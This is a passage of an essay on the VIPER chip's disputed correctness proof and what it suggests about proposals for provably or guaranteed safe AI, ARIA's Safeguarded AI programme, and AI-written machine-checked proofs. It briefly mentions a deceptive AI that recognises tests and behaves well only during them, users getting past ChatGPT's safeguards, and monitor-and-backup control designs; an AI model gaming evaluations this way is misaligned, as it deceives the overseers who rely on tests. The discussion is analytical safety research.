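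Reviewers liked the book but drew different conclusions from it. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist (2002), found MacKenzie "not at all dogmatic" about whether proof is a formal exercise or a social process. Hayes thought that philosophical objections hardly mattered, because more mundane difficulties stop most software proofs first. For example, the instruction `x = y + 1` also changes `y` if both names refer to the same place in memory, and a proof has to allow for this everywhere.

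Richard Clayton was much harsher about the field. In *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (Times Higher Education, 2002), he said that 50 years of work had produced nothing of significant practical use, and that the 1979 paper "still rings true". This was too strong even then. In the 1990s Praxis had built an information system for London's air traffic controllers from a formal specification. Jones and Thomas (a co-founder of Praxis) report that it failed so rarely that the staff forgot how to restart it and needed retraining. The example supports precise specification more than proof, since Praxis had few tools for proving anything at that level. Better evidence for proof came later, from the C compiler CompCert. A reader of Lipton's post quotes researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in the proved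 part of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

Groce thinks type checkers and model checkers have answered some of the 1979 arguments. A type checker automatically tests whether each operation in a program receives the right kind of data. A model checker searches the possible states of a system for one that breaks a rule, and prints the steps that lead to any it finds. Neither requires anyone to read a long proof, and programmers can rerun both after every change, which answers the complaint that real programs change too often to verify. RSRE's NODEN had similar advantages. But these tools check only the properties somebody has thought to state, so Lipton's question about the specification remains.

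### The lawsuits that did not follow

MacKenzie went further in *Knowing Machines*. He predicted that even if everyone agreed that proofs must be formal, people would go to court over the rules of logic themselves, and he had two candidate rules in mind.

One is the law of the excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. It allows proofs that something exists without identifying it. For example, it can be used to prove that there are irrational numbers $a$ and $b$ for which $a^b$ is rational. If $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ is rational, take $a = b = \sqrt{2}$. If it is irrational, take $a = \sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ and $b = \sqrt{2}$, which gives $a^b = \sqrt{2}^{\,2} = 2$. The argument doesn't show which pair works, so constructivist mathematicians reject it. HOL uses the law freely.

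The other candidate is the rule that a contradiction implies everything. Suppose that John is a man and also that he isn't. Then "John is a man or the moon is made of green cheese" is true, because its first half is. But we also supposed that John isn't a man, so the moon must be made of green cheese. Some logicians find this absurd, but to avoid it they have to reject one of the steps, and each step looks valid.

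No similar lawsuit seems to have followed. In *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, the announcement of a talk at Princeton, MacKenzie (2003) still called the VIPER case "the first litigation" about the meaning of proof and named no second. In fairness to him, he expected such disputes only once formal proofs had gained commercial and regulatory weight, and British defence rules moved towards giving such proofs less weight.

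There is probably a deeper reason too. L. E. J. Brouwer, the best-known critic of the excluded middle, objected to it only for infinite collections. A chip has a finite number of states, so checking them all would in principle settle any question about what the chip does in a single step, and even a constructivist accepts that the answer is yes or no. The green-cheese rule does harm only if a proof's assumptions contradict each other. That can happen, and the theorem is then worthless, but a lawyer who discovered the contradiction would attack the assumptions, not the rule. An aggrieved buyer also has easier targets than logic. Teknis and Charter complained that the makers had promised a proof they did not have.

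## Do the lessons of VIPER apply to proposals for provably safe AI?

Some AI researchers want every powerful AI system to come with a proof that it is safe, and would build computers that cannot run a system without one. These proposals have most of the gaps that VIPER had, and the gaps are usually larger. The exception is VIPER's unfinished proof, because AI systems now write machine-checked proofs quickly and cheaply.

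### What the proof would cover

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest proposal. Each program would carry a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the hardware would check the proof before running the program. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and one checker the paper mentions is only 300 lines long. People could then let an AI they do not trust write both the program and the proof. The paper would also require proofs for drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines. The factories and synthesis machines would make nothing without a proof that it was safe.

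*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of such approaches, called guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The certificate can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or just an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the probability that it does. Since nobody can be sure which world model is right, the definition allows a whole set $M$ of them. The guarantee might then be

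$$P_m(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every model } m \text{ in } M.$$

This is a statement about the models. Suppose there is a probability $\delta$ that the real world behaves like none of them. Then we can conclude only that the probability of a violation in the real world is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is 1%, this bound is about 1%. The true risk may be much lower, because a wrong model needn't lead to an accident, but the proof can't show that. Once $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\delta$, a better proof barely lowers the bound, so any substantial improvement has to come from a better model.

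### VIPER's gaps on a larger scale

VIPER is only an analogy, since a chip with a fixed instruction set is far simpler than an AI system acting in the world. But the analogy helps show which gaps would be harder to close for AI.

The gap between intention and specification is much wider for AI than it was for VIPER. VIPER's designers got a conditional jump wrong in their specification, and could correct it by asking themselves what they had meant. A safety specification for AI might have to define harm and what it means to cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise, though theoretical proposals exist. They also want society to decide collectively how much risk is acceptable, which a few engineers can't do among themselves.

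VIPER's specification also left out some behaviour, such as resets and memory time-outs. Such omissions are not allowed under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, which requires that the world model should cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification. Where the details are unknown, the model should if feasible allow for more than can really happen. The designers of the FM8502 did this when they proved their processor correct for arbitrary memory delays. But a delay is a single number, and it is much harder to allow for everything people might do with an AI system's advice. A model that is too cautious is also useless, because if any action might have any effect, no system can be shown to meet the specification.

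Cohn's proofs relied on operating assumptions, for example that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction. An engineer can protect a reset line, but the assumptions behind a proof about an AI system would be harder to protect, since intelligent adversaries would look for ways to break them. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations just by being in use.

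Translation would remain a problem too. Somebody translated VIPER's block model by hand from ELLA into logic, and no proof covered that step. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to convert what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. A proof about the code would apply to the network only if somebody also proved that the two behave alike. Deploying the code instead of the network would remove the need for that second proof, but might lose some of the network's abilities.

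Tegmark and Omohundro say that their hardware would obey its rules because breaking them would be "provably physically impossible", rather than from fear of a court's sanctions. By Cohn's argument, no proof can establish this about a real device, which an attacker can overheat or cut open. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a program can't get around a machine that works as modelled. But if the machine didn't work as modelled, its buyers might well sue, as Charter did.

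### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He maintains a popular program for testing software and likes formal verification, but he would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why. He was especially scathing about proving DNA safe for humans, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of the RNA in human cells does.

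Physicists already know the basic laws that govern everyday matter, but nobody can calculate from those laws what a new strand of DNA will do in a human body. Even proofs about software can depend on a description of the outside world. To prove that an AI agent's ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a hospital's database, one would need a formal description of that database, including the bug.

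A better reply is that a model can be useful without being complete. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers don't model every atom, and they leave a margin for what they don't know. But they could also learn from thousands of earlier bridges, including those that collapsed, and nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people.

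Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the alternative, testing, needs strong assumptions. The test cases have to resemble real use, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. This criticism of testing is fair, and it suggests that guaranteed safe AI has one advantage despite Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because its assumptions are written down where outsiders can challenge them.

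Tegmark and Omohundro argue for proof mainly because they expect powerful AI to create much stronger adversaries, which would find the weaknesses in any system without a proof of safety. Engineers don't need a method that can verify every possible program, because they can design systems to be easier to prove safe. Tegmark and Omohundro would often have AI write the code and its proof together. Their argument is strong for software, where a proof can rule out whole classes of attack. For biology, it shows only that a proof would be valuable, not that anyone could produce one.

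VIPER is an early example of a system designed so that it could be proved correct, and many potential buyers found the chip too simple and slow. Hatfield-Dodds expects a similar problem with AI, where explicit, verifiable software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He is happy to use verifiable software where it does perform better, but somebody will still have to deal with the risks from machine learning systems used for other tasks.

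### Britain's programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the idea, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since changed much of this. It stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to its verification tools. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where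 it is spending £22 million on eight projects. One aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She still lists power grids and medical devices among the long-term applications. ARIA attributes the programme's change of focus to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world, so the change isn't a concession to the critics. But their objection is weakest in the programme's new field, because a processor's instructions, unlike a hospital patient, have an exact description.

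### Proofs become cheap

For decades the main obstacle to proof was the amount of work it took. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Ammann recalls that seL4 held up when expert attackers spent a long time trying to break into real systems that used it, including a helicopter. But few organisations could afford that much work.

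AI has changed this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explained that proofs suit language models so well because it doesn't matter if a model makes things up. A small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model has to try again. HOL's small core gave Cohn the same protection against her mistakes.

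In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied the method to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that the code meets them for all inputs up to a certain size. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

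The claim is a good example of how to describe a proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that on any input under 64 MB, each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). This holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

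The guarantee is far stronger than any test could give, since the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. But it covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use, and it doesn't cover whether the results are right. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would pass unless the test program checked the output. Most phones and laptops don't have RISC-V processors, so they run different compiled code, which would need another proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof of this type for one program on x86, the usual processor design for PCs.

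In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have verified and list what they took on trust. Anthropic's claim meets that standard, but Charter's "proof that the chip conforms" did not.

The older habit survives, though. In October 2025 the firm Succinct Labs announced that it had partnered with the security firm Nethermind to formally verify the correctness of all the core "chips" of its SP1 Hypercube. These chips are parts of a virtual machine, not silicon. Cody Gunton later reviewed the work and found that it established strong security properties for certain parts. He also listed its known limitations and further gaps that had just been discovered.

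Easier proofs would have helped VIPER a great deal. Cohn stopped mostly because of the labour involved, and a current model could probably finish her proof or find a pair of formulas that don't match. But it couldn't establish whether the specification was what the designers wanted, and if the specification is wrong, AI will prove the wrong theorem just as easily.

### Where the faults turned up

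Ten AI agents used the proof language Lean to write and verify lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in April 2026, a tester gave Claude the code without the theorems, so that Claude wouldn't know the code had been verified, and let it search for bugs. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code.

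It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive file headers, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several billion gigabytes would make the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and every proof about one takes for granted. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime asks for $n + 24$ bytes of memory, but it calculates with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at $2^{64}$. If $n = 2^{64} - 1$, then

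$$n + 24 = 2^{64} + 23 \rightarrow 23,$$

so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read a vastly larger amount into them. An unchecked overflow of this general kind was one of the things that VIPER's designers had built their chip to stop on.

In VIPER's terms, the archive reader was a case of omitted behaviour and the runtime a case of a false assumption. A 2011 study of the CompCert compiler found much the same pattern, with some bugs in the unproved front end but none in the proved part.

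Such tests mostly look for crashes, however, so they would miss many faults in a specification. The lean-zip theorem shows how easily this could happen, because on its own it would also be true of a program that "compresses" a file by leaving it unchanged.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Their firm sells verification, but Keles, who is more sceptical, sees a similar problem. People used to trust a verified system partly because experts had reviewed it for years, and AI now produces far more verified software than experts can review. Most of this software will have nobody to read its specification closely, as Cohn, Brock and Hunt read VIPER's.

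Ammann accepts that trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help people examine them. She also wants buyers to be able to check that a proof is about the system they are getting. VIPER failed that check, since Cohn and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents. The check is now fairly easy for software, because a proof about compiled code refers to an exact string of bytes, which anyone can compare with the bytes on their own machine. Such a proof also removes the need to trust the compiler, as Keles notes, but people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

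### Systems without a design to verify

The libraries that Claude verified and lean-zip were all ordinary programs, and a neural network is harder to verify. VIPER's team could describe their chip at four levels because people had designed it that way, so each proof had to cover only the small step between two levels. Training produces a network's billions of numerical weights without any such descriptions. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model far too large for verification tools. Treating its rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but he thinks it would make the conclusions irrelevant. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree that language models are too messy to verify, and they expect the powerful systems people deploy under their scheme will generally not be neural networks.

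Some proofs about networks are possible when the network controls something simple. Suppose one regulates the water in a tank. Let $x$ be the level in centimetres above or below the target, and let $u(x)$ be the change the network makes at each step, so that the next level is $x + u(x)$. The level must never be more than 10 cm from the target. It is enough to show that the squared distance $x^2$ never grows:

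$$(x + u)^2 \le x^2, \quad \text{which means that } u \text{ lies between } 0 \text{ and } -2x.$$

If the network's output lies in that range for every $x$ from −10 to 10, then a level that starts within the limits stays there forever. Nobody has to understand why the network produces the values it does. The certificate here is the function $x^2$, which is an example of a Lyapunov function. For more complicated systems nobody can write a certificate by hand, but Ammann describes how researchers can train a second network to act as one. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding it.

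The tank also shows the limits of the method. A network that never does anything passes the test, because the water level in the model then doesn't change. If the real tank leaks 1 cm at each step, a level that starts at −5 is out of bounds after six steps. The proof is still valid for the model, in which the tank doesn't leak.

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and put verified parts around it. Ammann describes a system in which a monitor watches the main controller and a back-up can take over, with a proof about how the whole system behaves. VIPER stopped when it detected a possible error for much the same reason. The arrangement suits a water tank or a power grid, where the monitor can measure whether a limit is near and the back-up can take a safe action. For a language model that gives advice or writes code, somebody would first have to define what the monitor should measure.
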